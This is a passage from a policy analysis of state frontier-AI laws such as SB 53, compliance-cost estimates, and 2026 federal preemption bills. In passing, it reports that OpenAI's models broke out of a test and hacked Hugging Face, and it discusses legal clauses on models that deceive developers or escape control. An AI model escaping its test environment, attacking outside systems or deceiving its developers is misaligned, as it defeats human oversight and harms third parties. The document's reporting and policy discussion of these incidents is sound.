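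Nobody has shown that SB 53 reduced the risk of a catastrophe. Companies disclosed more escapes and break-ins in 2026 than in any earlier year, but this doesn't show that the law failed, because models had become much better at hacking and companies became more willing to discuss incidents once OpenAI and Hugging Face had done so.

Comparing 2025 with 2026 cannot isolate the law's effect on security, because most of the companies published frameworks in both years and faced other pressures in 2026. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model whose hacking abilities alarmed officials in Washington, and in June the Commerce Department forced the company to withdraw a related model. A developer that tightened its security that summer could have been responding to the federal government, its customers, its rivals' accidents or California's law.

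Better evidence would come from inside the companies, but SB 53 does not require anyone to look for it. An auditor could connect the law directly to security by establishing that a developer had fixed a particular weakness because it was about to publish its framework, or because an employee had threatened to report the weakness.

### Box-ticking and help for attackers

Bullock's complaint about xAI is an example of a general objection, that companies will fill in the required headings without saying anything useful. The law's first year supports this objection, and also suggests that companies face more risk under the law for specific promises than for vague ones. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of violations because OpenAI had committed to specific safeguards and documents. Another company might reasonably respond by writing its next framework more like xAI's.

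Defenders of disclosure laws answer that lawmakers should add to them. Regulators could set a minimum quality for frameworks, and independent auditors could check them. Bullock favors both, and still thinks California was right to start with light regulation. But he doubts that a state can do either well. Illinois gives no agency explicit power to write detailed standards for its audits, and the companies will choose and pay their own auditors. Bullock expects auditors to compete to cause companies the least trouble. Illinois bans fees that depend on the audit's result, which makes this less likely, but an auditor who wants to be rehired the next year still has a reason to be lenient.

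Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53's low demands made a violation "especially embarrassing", because a company only has to adopt a plan of its choice, describe it honestly and follow it. Embarrassment may work on OpenAI, which answered the accusation within days, but it is unlikely to make a company strengthen a plan that commits it to almost nothing.

SB 53 deals fairly well with the other objection, that published security plans help thieves and hostile governments. Developers may redact sensitive details, as JD Supra's *California SB 53* explains, and their incident reports and internal-risk summaries go to the state in confidence. The July attack also did not depend on public documents, because the models found the flaw in OpenAI's package service themselves.

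Secrecy also hurts defenders. Arnold and Llerena point out that a software flaw found in one incident may exist at many other companies, which cannot repair it if nobody tells them. They want governments to be able to pass such warnings on, and they credit outside experts with much of the useful analysis of the Hugging Face attack. A company with poor security can also use the redaction rule to hide that fact. An investigator could later demand the full text, which the company has to keep, but by then attackers may already have broken in.

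## What divergent state laws cost AI developers

Very few state AI bills concern frontier models, although supporters of preemption often begin their case with the total number of bills. Legislators introduced more than a thousand in 2025, and by June 2026 they were considering more than 1,500, according to Goodwin's *Congress and State Lawmakers Are Racing to Keep Up With AI* (2026). Most of these bills fail, and most of those that pass place no duties on AI companies.

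### How many AI laws there are

MultiState's *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025* counted 144 new AI laws in 2025, up from 99 in 2024. A Stanford report that Goodwin cites found 150, and a center at New York University found 159. The totals depend on what counts as an AI law. MultiState's broad definition includes study committees, budget items, self-driving cars and facial recognition.

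The same problem affects counts of bills. The National Conference of State Legislatures tracked 589 bills on private-sector AI in 2025, according to IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) found only 210 that could directly or indirectly affect private companies' AI. In its chart of bills by category, frontier and foundation models accounted for 2.9%.

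MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) counted 136 AI laws that states had enacted by 21 November 2025. Of these, 65 dealt with deepfakes and 19 regulated only government agencies. Only 26 placed mandates on private developers or deployers, and 15 of those concerned narrow uses such as health insurance, rent-setting or food delivery. SB 53 was the only one that addressed catastrophic risk from frontier models until the RAISE Act was enacted in December. The Institute for Family Studies (2026) cited the figure of 26 to argue that the White House had exaggerated the patchwork of state laws.

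States passed 109 AI laws in 2026 by 1 July, down from 121 by the same date in 2025, according to *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026). The number of states that had passed at least one fell from 39 to 29. Fourteen of the new laws covered companion chatbots, and at least six restricted health insurers' use of AI. On frontier models, Illinois legislators had passed SB 315, and Connecticut had adopted only whistleblower protections for frontier developers' employees.

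A frontier developer must therefore follow three full frontier laws, plus the Connecticut provision. OpenAI and Google also sell chatbots and business tools, so many of the other laws apply to them, but those laws would cost them the same if SB 53 had never passed.

### What the large estimates measure

Complying with any AI law costs a company money, even if it is a single national law. Complying with several state laws costs more if they require duplicate work or set different rules. Only that extra cost is a reason to prefer one national law to several equally strict state laws. The best-known estimates mostly measure the cost of regulation itself.

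The most prominent estimate of what a patchwork of state laws would cost is about privacy, and it comes from ITIF, a think tank that wants Congress to preempt state privacy laws. Its 2022 paper, *The Looming Cost of a Patchwork of State Privacy Laws*, projected that fifty state laws would cost out-of-state businesses $98 billion to $112 billion a year, including $20 billion to $23 billion for small businesses.

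ITIF scored each state by how many of 15 kinds of privacy restriction it had passed between 2003 and 2021. It added other states' restrictions, weighted by each state's share of data-heavy business, and adjusted the result for how much each industry spends on software per worker. It then estimated how industries' profits changed with the score and used that estimate to project the effect of every state having its own law.

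The score rises with the number of restrictions, whether or not they differ, so fifty identical laws would seem to cost as much as fifty conflicting ones. The projection also has not come true, because most states with general privacy laws have followed Virginia's. Crenshaw (2026) of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce acknowledged this pattern while arguing for a federal law.

ITIF has also estimated that one national privacy law as strict as California's or Europe's would cost $122 billion a year, according to Inside Cybersecurity's *ITIF warns in research report*. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the patchwork figure leaves out what companies pay under their own state's law. But they suggest that much of the cost comes from strict rules and would remain if Congress made the same rules federal law.

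California's official figures are better documented. The California Privacy Protection Agency (2024) expected its proposed rules on cybersecurity audits, privacy risk assessments and automated decisions to cost 52,326 businesses $3.5 billion in the first year, more than half of it for the audits. The agency then narrowed the rules, which cut the estimated ten-year cost from $9.725 billion to $4.835 billion, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Privacy Regulator Finalizes Automated Decisionmaking, Cybersecurity, and Risk Assessment Regulations* (2025) reported. That reduction came from changing one state's requirements and did not make state laws more alike.

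The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* for its final rules estimated that a typical business would pay $6,058 to $65,312 initially and $20,431 a year afterwards. The agency entered "none" for any extra cost from differences between state and federal rules. It estimated that a reduction in cybercrime would bring $282 billion in benefits over ten years. These totals should be treated with some caution, because the form seems to put the cost of a less stringent alternative at $7.8 billion, more than that of the rules the agency adopted.

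The Colorado General Assembly's official fiscal note (2024) on the state's 2024 algorithmic discrimination law discussed penalties and state revenue. The job-loss figures that critics quote come from the Common Sense Institute (2025), a free-enterprise think tank. Its prediction of about 40,000 lost jobs in 2030 depends on the assumption that the law would raise production costs by 1% in six industries. The institute chose 1% to show what even a small increase could do.

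To estimate the effect on AI developers, the institute used a finding that the amount raised in an average venture-capital deal fell by 39.6% after the GDPR, the European Union's general privacy law. When it applied a drop of that size to venture investment in Colorado, it estimated that the state would lose 764 jobs. When it applied roughly the same percentage to the whole technology sector's contribution to growth, the estimate rose to 30,359. The difference comes from the institute's choice of what to apply the percentage to, not from anything in the law.

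Crenshaw and Richards (2025) extended this work to the whole country for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. They reported that applying Colorado's rules nationwide could eliminate 92,000 jobs by slowing small businesses' investment in AI. If productivity fell by 1%, the losses could reach 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion of output. Every state has the same law in this scenario, so none of the predicted losses come from differences between state laws. Colorado replaced the law before it took effect, so nobody can check the predictions against what happened.

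The largest figure comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that, according to CFO Dive, lobbies for Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google. CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) claimed that preemption would improve the federal budget by $600 billion by 2035. Of this, $561 billion is tax revenue from all the economic growth that the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group, expects from AI. CCIA credits that whole gain to preemption, as if AI would add nothing to the economy while state laws remained in force. It calls the estimate conservative because it used the lowest of four growth forecasts, but choosing a lower forecast does not correct this error.

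Some cost estimates don't depend on differences between American state laws. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates that complying with the European Union's AI Act, a single law for the whole Union, could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems, or add 17% to development costs. The James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, modeled strict AI rules, whether adopted by Florida or imposed from outside, and estimated that the state would lose $38 billion a year. That figure depends on how strict the rules are, and the three frontier laws are much less strict than most of the rules in these studies.

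### The cost of one, two and three frontier laws

None of these studies estimates the cost of the frontier laws as enacted. The California Legislature's fiscal analysis of SB 53 covered state spending, such as planning for CalCompute and enforcing the whistleblower rules. Published estimates of hours and pay still allow a rough calculation of developers' costs.

Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, asked leading language models how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply with the June 2025 version of the RAISE Act. Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. These figures may be too high for the laws that passed, because the June version still required outside audits and banned unreasonably risky releases. They are also guesses by language models, and Rinehart stressed how widely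 they varied.

In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, Rinehart (2025) gives an hourly wage of $100.61, which California's economists used for lawyers, and a crowdsourced market rate of $395 for some software engineers, used here as a deliberately high figure. At these rates, one state law costs a developer between $108,000 (1,070 hours at $100.61) and $1.11 million (2,810 hours at $395) in the first year.

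Complying in a second state should take less work because the developer can reuse most of what it did for the first. New York, like California, accepts a system card as the transparency report, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The company still has to register, compare the wording of the laws and send its summaries of internal risk to another office. The table assumes each additional state takes a quarter of the hours of the first, or about 270 to 700 hours in the first year.

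That assumption fits one official estimate. Under President Biden, the Commerce Department proposed that frontier developers report to it every quarter. It expected this to take 5,000 hours a year in total for up to 15 companies, or about 333 hours each. The U.S. Chamber, TechNet and CCIA said the estimate was far too low. The last column therefore shows the cost if a developer could reuse nothing and had to do all the work three times.

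| | One state | Each further state | Three states | Three states, no reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | $108,000 to $1.11 million | $27,000 to $277,000 | $161,000 to $1.66 million | $323,000 to $3.33 million |
| Share of $500 million revenue | 0.02% to 0.22% | 0.005% to 0.06% | 0.03% to 0.33% | 0.06% to 0.67% |
| Each later year | $28,000 to $632,000 | $7,000 to $158,000 | $42,000 to $948,000 | $85,000 to $1.90 million |
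| Share of $500 million revenue | 0.006% to 0.13% | 0.001% to 0.03% | 0.008% to 0.19% | 0.02% to 0.38% |

Replacing the three laws with one federal law containing the same duties would save a developer at the revenue threshold at most about $316,000 a year after the first year, or 0.06% of revenue. The chief executive of a cryptocurrency payments company gave a much higher estimate of the cost of the Commerce Department's reporting rule, $570,000 to $815,500 a year for each company. Even if complying with the second and third states' laws cost $815,500 a year each, the total would be only about 0.33% of the developer's revenue.

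The table leaves out what a developer spends on testing and security. These can be its largest safety expenses, but the developer chooses most of them when it writes its framework and would incur many of them without the laws. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that developers that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must also supply a framework, so state laws account for only part of the cost of writing one. The RAISE Act's sponsors argued in *Europe's New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary* (New York State Senate, 2025) that companies willing to sign that code could hardly call similar state duties impossible.

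Registration fees are harder to predict. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* requires large frontier developers to pay proportional shares of the new oversight office's full costs, but sets no amount or limit. If ten developers split a $5 million budget equally, each would pay $500,000 a year, more than the combined cost of the second and third states' paperwork.

### Why different audits would cost more

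The calculation also leaves out Illinois's yearly independent audit, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls "a significant new obligation". No published price for such an audit is known. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* says that delaying the audit requirement until 2028 gives people time to build the necessary expertise. The first audits may be expensive if few firms can do them.

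If an audit took ten people 1,000 hours each, about half a working year, it would cost $1.5 million at the $148 an hour that Rinehart gives for cybersecurity consultants. At $395 an hour, it would cost just under $4 million. Those costs are 0.3% to 0.8% of revenue for a developer with $500 million a year, and even the lower figure is more than the paperwork for all three states is likely to cost.

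If California and New York then also required audits and neither accepted the Illinois one, the developer would pay $4.4 million to $11.9 million a year, or 0.9% to 2.4% of revenue. The two extra audits would cost at least nine times as much as the duplicated paperwork. Audits could make a patchwork of frontier laws expensive, but so far only Illinois requires them.

The value of a second audit depends on what it examines. If New York required another firm to repeat Illinois's compliance check under slightly different headings, the public would gain little for the money. States could avoid this duplication by accepting one another's audits, and Congress could require them to do so without lowering any state's standards. But if New York's auditor tested whether the safeguards worked, the state would learn something new, and a federal law requiring the same test would cost just as much.

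### The small-company argument

State laws may hurt startups most, since large companies can pay for compliance. An opinion article, Fortune's *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026), argued that big technology firms have compliance departments larger than entire startups, so state laws are a "manageable cost of doing business" for them and an "insurmountable barrier to entry" for their smaller rivals. On this view, regulation protects the large companies that legislators want to restrain.

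The frontier laws give little reason for this worry, though it is reasonable about regulation in general. A startup that builds a product on OpenAI's or Anthropic's model has not trained a frontier model, so these laws place no duties on it. According to National Law Review, a startup that trains its own frontier model but earns less than $500 million does not need a safety framework. Its transparency report can also be short. Training at that scale is expensive. SB 1047 would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, which is far more than anyone has suggested a transparency report would cost.

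The revenue threshold does put a developer that has just passed $500 million at a disadvantage, because it takes on the same duties as Google with much less revenue to pay for them. Even so, on the highest figures used here, three audits and all the duplicated paperwork would cost it about 3% of its revenue. Without the extra audits, the share would be far smaller.

The argument that divergent state laws burden small companies is much stronger for laws on ordinary uses of AI than for frontier laws. A startup that sells a companion chatbot nationwide has to follow more than a dozen state laws. California, for example, requires it to remind children every three hours to take a break, and Brennen found that bills with Republican support were more likely to include strong age checks and parental oversight. Those differences can require separate engineering work as well as more paperwork. The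 startup would still have to follow all these laws if a federal bill overrode only the frontier laws.

Business groups also exaggerate how many small firms the broader rules cover. Crenshaw and Richards wrote that California's privacy and automated-decision rules would cost the state's small businesses nearly $16,000 a year, then warned that a local coffee shop owner would hesitate to use AI to expand across state lines. The figure matches the privacy agency's estimate for small businesses subject to the rules, which the agency puts at between 6,915 and 27,659 firms. Very few coffee shops are among them, because the rules cover only businesses that have revenue above roughly $28 million, handle many Californians' personal data, or earn most of their money from selling such data.

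The Chamber's survey is better evidence of how owners feel. It found that 65% of small businesses were worried about litigation and compliance costs from conflicting AI laws, and that a third would cut back their use of AI if they had to follow rules like Colorado's and California's. If owners cut back because they wrongly believe a law covers them, the economic loss is still real, but clearer guidance would be a less drastic remedy than preemption.

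### Uncertainty, delay and open models

Companies can lose money preparing for a law that never takes effect. Colorado replaced its AI law weeks before it was due to start, and the FTC then suggested that federal law might preempt even the milder replacement, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026). Companies that had prepared for the original law had wasted much of that work and still couldn't be sure which rules would apply.

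*Colorado's AI-regulation missteps offer lessons for state and federal lawmakers* (2026), a Colorado Sun opinion piece that the Colorado Chamber of Commerce republished, blamed the state's 2024 AI law for helping to start an exodus of technology companies. Its evidence came from the chamber's own foundation. Companies may well have reconsidered their plans, but the vague wording of one state's law could have caused that even if no state laws conflicted. Federal officials added to the uncertainty by threatening state laws they had no power to cancel.

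CCIA describes three other ways differing laws could slow AI down. Developers might delay products while they build separate versions for each state, offer fewer products in smaller markets, or pay more for insurance against lawsuits. The frontier laws give developers little reason to do any of this. They don't require state-specific versions of a model or approval before release, and only the attorneys general can sue over the publishing and reporting rules. No developer is known to have postponed a model because of SB 53, though the federal government restricted or delayed releases in 2026 on national-security grounds.

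Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, raise a harder problem that the cost studies leave out of their estimates. SB 53 lets developers publish a model's weights, but it requires large developers to explain how they limit catastrophic risks, and anyone who has the weights can remove many of the model's safeguards. A cautious company might keep its weights private, which would hurt the startups and researchers who rely on free models.

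The law is also unclear about whether a startup that downloads and adapts someone else's frontier model becomes a frontier developer itself. The computing threshold counts the original training as well as fine-tuning, so the startup might meet it without having paid for the original training. The three states share the wording that causes this problem, and a federal law with the same definition would keep it.

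### Whether AI tools lower the cost

*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) argues that developers will eventually have to automate compliance, because people cannot check fast-changing AI systems quickly enough. It is a plan for future research and does not measure any savings. No known study has compared a frontier developer's compliance costs with and without AI tools.

Language models should be good at the work that similar state laws duplicate, such as comparing statutes, tracking deadlines and adapting one incident report for several state offices. Frontier developers have better access to these tools than anyone. If the tools halved the hours in the table, complying with the second and third states' laws would cost a developer at most about $158,000 a year after the first year. The tools would save less time on deciding how dangerous a model is or whether an event counts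 as an incident, since people at the company still have to take responsibility for those judgments.

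## March to August 2026: House bills that trade a federal standard for state power

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws and offered almost no new regulation of developers in return. Four months later, a Republican and a Democrat in the House introduced a bill that would override much less state law and let the commerce secretary suspend a dangerous model. Much of the shift came after AI models suddenly became better at hacking computer systems.

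### The White House framework

The framework that Trump had ordered in December came out on 20 March. Its four pages contain 27 recommendations, according to Digital Health Insights' *White House AI plan sets up clash in Congress* (2026). The main one was that Congress should preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", as quoted in Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws* (2026). The White House also wanted to displace state laws on developers' liability and opposed creating a new federal agency to write AI rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026). Together, these proposals would have taken away much of the states' power over developers.

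Senator Ed Markey said the same day, in *Senator Markey Statement on Trump Executive Order* (2026), that Trump was repaying "Big Tech's campaign donations". He asked Congress to pass his bill protecting the states' right to regulate AI. Representative Ted Lieu of California, who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, also opposed the framework.

Other Democrats were more open to a deal. Politico's *Trump’s partisan AI pitch stalls on the Hill* (2026) reported in April that neither Maria Cantwell nor Chuck Schumer, the Senate minority leader, had publicly denounced the framework. Mark Warner of Virginia was willing to preempt state laws if the federal law contained real safeguards, but he doubted that the parties could agree soon. Representative Lori Trahan later told Hendrix (2026), in an interview in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, that preemption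 without a meaningful federal standard "is a moratorium" and that she would not sign one.

### Mythos, the June order and the export controls

Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April, and the model's hacking ability changed the administration's position. Bullock writes that officials who had dismissed the national-security risks of AI began to discuss them, and even considered requiring developers to get approval before releasing a model, as drug companies must for new drugs. Trahan wrote that Mythos had led her to support a bill that included preemption.

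In early June, Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary program, led by the National Security Agency, to test frontier models' offensive hacking abilities before release. The order asks some companies to give the government 30 days to review a model, according to The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*.

On 12 June the administration went much further, using export-control powers to forbid Anthropic to give foreign nationals access to Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* explains that Anthropic shut out all its users to avoid breaking the order. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, said the government had given no public explanation.

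The federal government had just withdrawn a model as dangerous, using powers that Congress wrote for other purposes. None of the three state frontier laws lets an official do that, although supporters of preemption had presented the states as the main threat to AI companies. Bullock objected that federal officials had improvised the decision, on doubtful legal authority and without giving the company a hearing. He did not try to settle whether it was justified. Developers now had a new reason to want a federal statute, since it could limit the federal government as well as the states.

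### The Great American AI Act

Trahan and Jay Obernolte had released a discussion draft of such a statute on 4 June, eight days before the export controls, with two more Democrats and two more Republicans. The draft, called the Great American AI Act, was 269 pages long and also covered AI education, labor statistics and layoffs.

Its rules for frontier developers came largely from SB 53, in places almost word for word. A company with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish and follow a safety framework, and developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives were in imminent danger. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found some important differences. An incident would count even if it hurt nobody, so developers would have to report the theft of a model's weights, but the draft left out SB 53's clause on models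 that deceive their developers.

The Commerce Department could also set a minimum quality for safety frameworks. California has no such power, so xAI can satisfy SB 53 with a few general statements. State attorneys general could choose to receive the companies' reports and could sue over violations. In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Obernolte and Trahan defended this arrangement as one standard with both federal and state enforcers.

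The largest addition was a system of licensed auditors, called independent verification organizations. Every large developer would have to hire one within a year and undergo a review every six months. The auditor would check whether the company followed its framework, as auditors in Illinois will, and whether the framework was good enough. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, would license the auditors. It could revoke a license if an auditor lost its independence or its methods became obsolete.

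CAISI would become something close to a regulator. The draft would move it out of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, let it pay experts more than the usual federal scale, and authorize $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. Congress would have to appropriate that money separately. CAISI's current appropriation is $15 million, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office.

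Bullock found two serious defects in these provisions. An auditor could report that a company's precautions were inadequate, but the draft did not clearly require the company to respond. The draft also protected whistleblowers only if they reported a violation of federal AI law. State law already protects most such employees in California, so the new protection added little, and it would not cover an engineer who reported a lawful but dangerous project. Trahan's office indicated that it might fix both defects.

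In exchange, the draft would stop states from making or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". It would exempt generally applicable laws, common-law claims and laws about what happens after a company deploys a model. The preemption would end after three years, which Trahan told Hendrix would force Congress to reconsider the policy, unlike Section 230, the 1996 law that shields internet companies from liability for what users post.

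Two software trade groups supported the draft, but members of both parties opposed it. The House Democrats' Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy said in *House AI Commission on AI Discussion Draft* (2026) that it "does not meet the enormity of the moment". The Washington Examiner reported that Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter". More than 130 organizations signed Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), a letter that described the ban on state regulation as the main part of the proposal and the rest as "wrapping". They accepted that some of the federal rules were worthwhile, but argued that Congress could pass those without giving the industry anything. State lawmakers also objected, in a letter published on 16 June by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026).

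### The FRONTIER Act

The sponsors kept the frontier-safety core, rewrote it and introduced it on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. OpenAI had disclosed two days earlier that its models had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and co-sponsor, cited the escape in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, 2026). The House sent the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

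The table compares Rep. Lori Trahan's summary of the June draft with the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs a safety framework | Frontier developers with over $500 million revenue | Frontier developers with over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion of AI spending in three years |
| Incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours |
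| Outside checks | Licensed auditor for every large developer | Yearly compliance audit for large developers; the very largest also need a licensed assessor |
| Power to suspend a model | None | Commerce secretary, if catastrophic risk is imminent |
| Whistleblowers | Protected if they report breaches of federal AI law | No provision |
| Regulator | CAISI, with $100 million a year authorized | New under secretary of commerce, with registration fees but no authorized budget |
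| State laws displaced | Laws specifically regulating model development | "New substantive obligations" on developers in three areas |
| End of the override | After three years | None |

The FRONTIER Act's new thresholds would cover a company that spends heavily on AI before it earns much revenue. A developer with $200 million of annual revenue and $2 billion of AI spending would need a safety framework under the Act but doesn't need one under SB 53. Any developer above the computing threshold would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents, whatever its revenue.

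The definition of a critical safety incident is much stronger than the one the three states share. It covers any unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights and any loss of control of the model, even if no one is hurt. It also restores the clause on deception. A developer that discovered on 1 March 2027 that a thief had copied a model's weights would have to report it by 4 March. In *Congress moves at tech pace*, Parshall (2026) reads "loss of control" to include a model that escapes from a test environment. If he is right, OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face attack under this definition. He still wants Congress to define the term so that a court cannot decide otherwise.

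A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would also need a licensed assessor. Parshall estimates that about five companies qualify. The assessor would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks and report at least every six months. The company would have 14 days to say how it will address any deficiency, and the assessor would have a week to say whether that is enough. But the bill still does not expressly require the company to correct the deficiency. Rules might add that duty. If they don't, the gap Bullock found in June remains unless the danger becomes imminent.

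If it does, the commerce secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals if the secretary finds that the danger continues. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and a person who willfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years. The company could demand a hearing, but courts could not review a provisional order until the secretary issued a final one, except on constitutional grounds. A mistaken order could therefore keep a product off the market for weeks before a judge examined the evidence.

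The bill also makes these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. This looks like a response to the June export controls. The provision might not prevent a repeat, since officials could cite another reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign rival.

Parshall complained that the government could learn only what developers volunteered about incidents. He is right about smaller developers, because the under secretary would receive a short report but could not demand documents or question employees. But the under secretary could order a special assessment of one of the very largest developers after an incident, so the complaint is slightly too harsh.

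### What each clause would do to four state laws

The phrase "specifically regulating" in the June draft does not appear in any existing preemption statute, so its reach is uncertain. Bullock contrasted it with the CAN-SPAM Act, which overrides state laws that "expressly" regulate commercial email. Under that wording, a judge looks at the text of the state law. He expected judges applying the June draft to look at what a state AI law does in practice, as the Supreme Court did with California's slaughterhouse rules. California had banned the sale of certain meat, and the Court treated the ban as a command to slaughterhouses because otherwise states could have evaded the federal statute through clever drafting.

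The draft also defined "development" broadly, to include choosing training objectives, training and fine-tuning a model, and deciding before release whether the model met safety thresholds. A law about deployed products could therefore be at risk of preemption if a company could realistically comply only by retraining its model.

The FRONTIER Act's override covers only disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting, so the two clauses would treat the following state laws quite differently.

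| State law | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Main duties almost certainly fall | Publishing and reporting duties probably fall |
| California's AB 2013 | Almost certainly falls | Very probably survives |
| Colorado's SB 189 | Almost certainly falls, at least for developers | Very probably survives |
| Child-safety chatbot law | Uncertain | Almost certainly survives |

The June draft clearly targeted SB 53, whose central requirement concerns how companies assess models before releasing them. Trahan's office listed SB 53 among the laws that the draft would "federalize". The law's rules on incidents involving models already in use were more likely to survive, because the draft exempted state laws on activities after deployment.

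The FRONTIER Act is less clear about SB 53 than the broader draft. Rep. Lori Trahan's summary names SB 53 as a target, but the bill bars states only from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new" obligations. California could argue that duties in force since January 2026 are not new, and that the sponsors dropped the June draft's ban on states "continu[ing] in effect" the laws it covered in July. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, which supports the bill, also describes the federal rules as taking precedence over new state laws. A company would answer that "enforce" covers existing laws and that "new" means additional to the federal duties. The company's reading fits the sponsors' purpose better, so SB 53 would probably lose its publishing and reporting rules. A careful drafter would settle the question in the bill's text rather than leave it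 to a judge.

SB 53's whistleblower protections would probably survive the FRONTIER Act because they limit how a company treats its employees. Their survival matters more than it did in June because the federal bill no longer protects whistleblowers.

Bullock and Trahan's office agreed that the June draft would have preempted AB 2013, which requires developers to summarize their training data. Her office objected that AB 2013 applies even to startups and open-source developers. The FRONTIER Act covers disclosures about training only when they relate to catastrophic risk. A list of the datasets behind an image generator has little to do with that risk, so the Act should not preempt AB 2013.

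Colorado's SB 189 replaced the state's 2024 act on algorithmic discrimination with a milder law. Bullock thought the June draft would almost certainly preempt it. There was still a good argument that the exception for deployment would protect any duties SB 189 places on businesses that use AI, and Trahan's office did not name it among the laws at risk. The FRONTIER Act would probably not preempt SB 189, because SB 189 is not about catastrophic risk.

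Chatbot laws were the hardest case in June. In *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), DLA Piper expected the draft to leave them unaffected. Bullock was less sure, citing Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act. Such a law regulates the companies that operate chatbots, but a company might have to change how it trains the model to comply. The draft would not have preempted a rule that a chatbot must remind children to take a break, since a company can add that to the product, but it might have preempted a rule that the model must never encourage self-harm. The FRONTIER Act removes most of the doubt by preserving laws that protect minors from harm caused by AI systems. That exception has no condition about developers, unlike the exception for deployers.

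The new clause may still preempt some state laws that don't concern catastrophic risk. Its section on incident reporting covers any "material failure of a safety mitigation" in an AI model, whether or not the failure could cause a catastrophe. It might therefore preempt a state law requiring developers to report a medical model's dangerous errors or a chatbot's harm to adults. This supports the warning in ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that judges could apply a clause about catastrophic risk to the safety of patients and consumers.

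The clause also seems not to preempt the strictest kind of frontier law. A state ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, like the one New York's legislature passed in 2025, is not a rule about disclosure, auditing or incident reports, and neither is a requirement to protect weights in a particular way. On the text alone, California could still set a security standard even if it could no longer make a company describe its security. Companies would surely argue that such a law frustrated Congress's purposes, as the carmaker successfully did in *Geier*. They might win, and even if they lost, a state that could not require audits or reports would struggle to enforce its standard.

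### The argument for federal capacity

Bullock supports federal frontier rules mainly because he thinks only the federal government can run them. He argues that AI could have extremely serious national-security effects within ten years, perhaps within two, and that the country may then need complex regulation quickly. The federal government has far more money and expertise than any state, and national security is its responsibility under both the Constitution and common sense. Agencies take a long time to acquire technical staff and experience, so he thinks Congress should start building that capacity before an emergency.

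Bullock's best example is auditing. Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted" standards, but none exist yet for frontier AI. The Commerce Department could write them and decide who may audit and when an auditor should lose its license. Bullock also doubted that New York's financial regulator, which does have rulemaking power, could supervise California software companies as rigorously.

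This is a strong argument for a federal program, but it doesn't show that Congress must displace state laws to create one. A federal floor would build the same expertise while leaving the states free to act. The override was needed to win Republican support, and Bullock treats it as a concession. He also admitted that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had shown little interest in AI safety, but thought a statute would be useful to whoever took the danger seriously later.

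The FRONTIER Act weakens the capacity argument in one respect. The June draft authorized a large budget for CAISI, while the July bill gives the work to an official appointed by the secretary without Senate confirmation or a fixed term. If Congress passed the bill without funding it, states would cede authority to an office that could not hire the experts whose scarcity was the reason for shifting authority to the federal government.

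### Why Bullock opposed the June draft

Bullock called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but judged that it would do more harm than good. It would have preempted state laws unrelated to frontier safety without replacing them. For example, Texas bans developing an AI system to produce child sexual abuse material, and he thought the draft would almost certainly preempt the parts of that law that cover development. He also considered this bad politics, because it turned child-safety groups against a bill they might otherwise have ignored.

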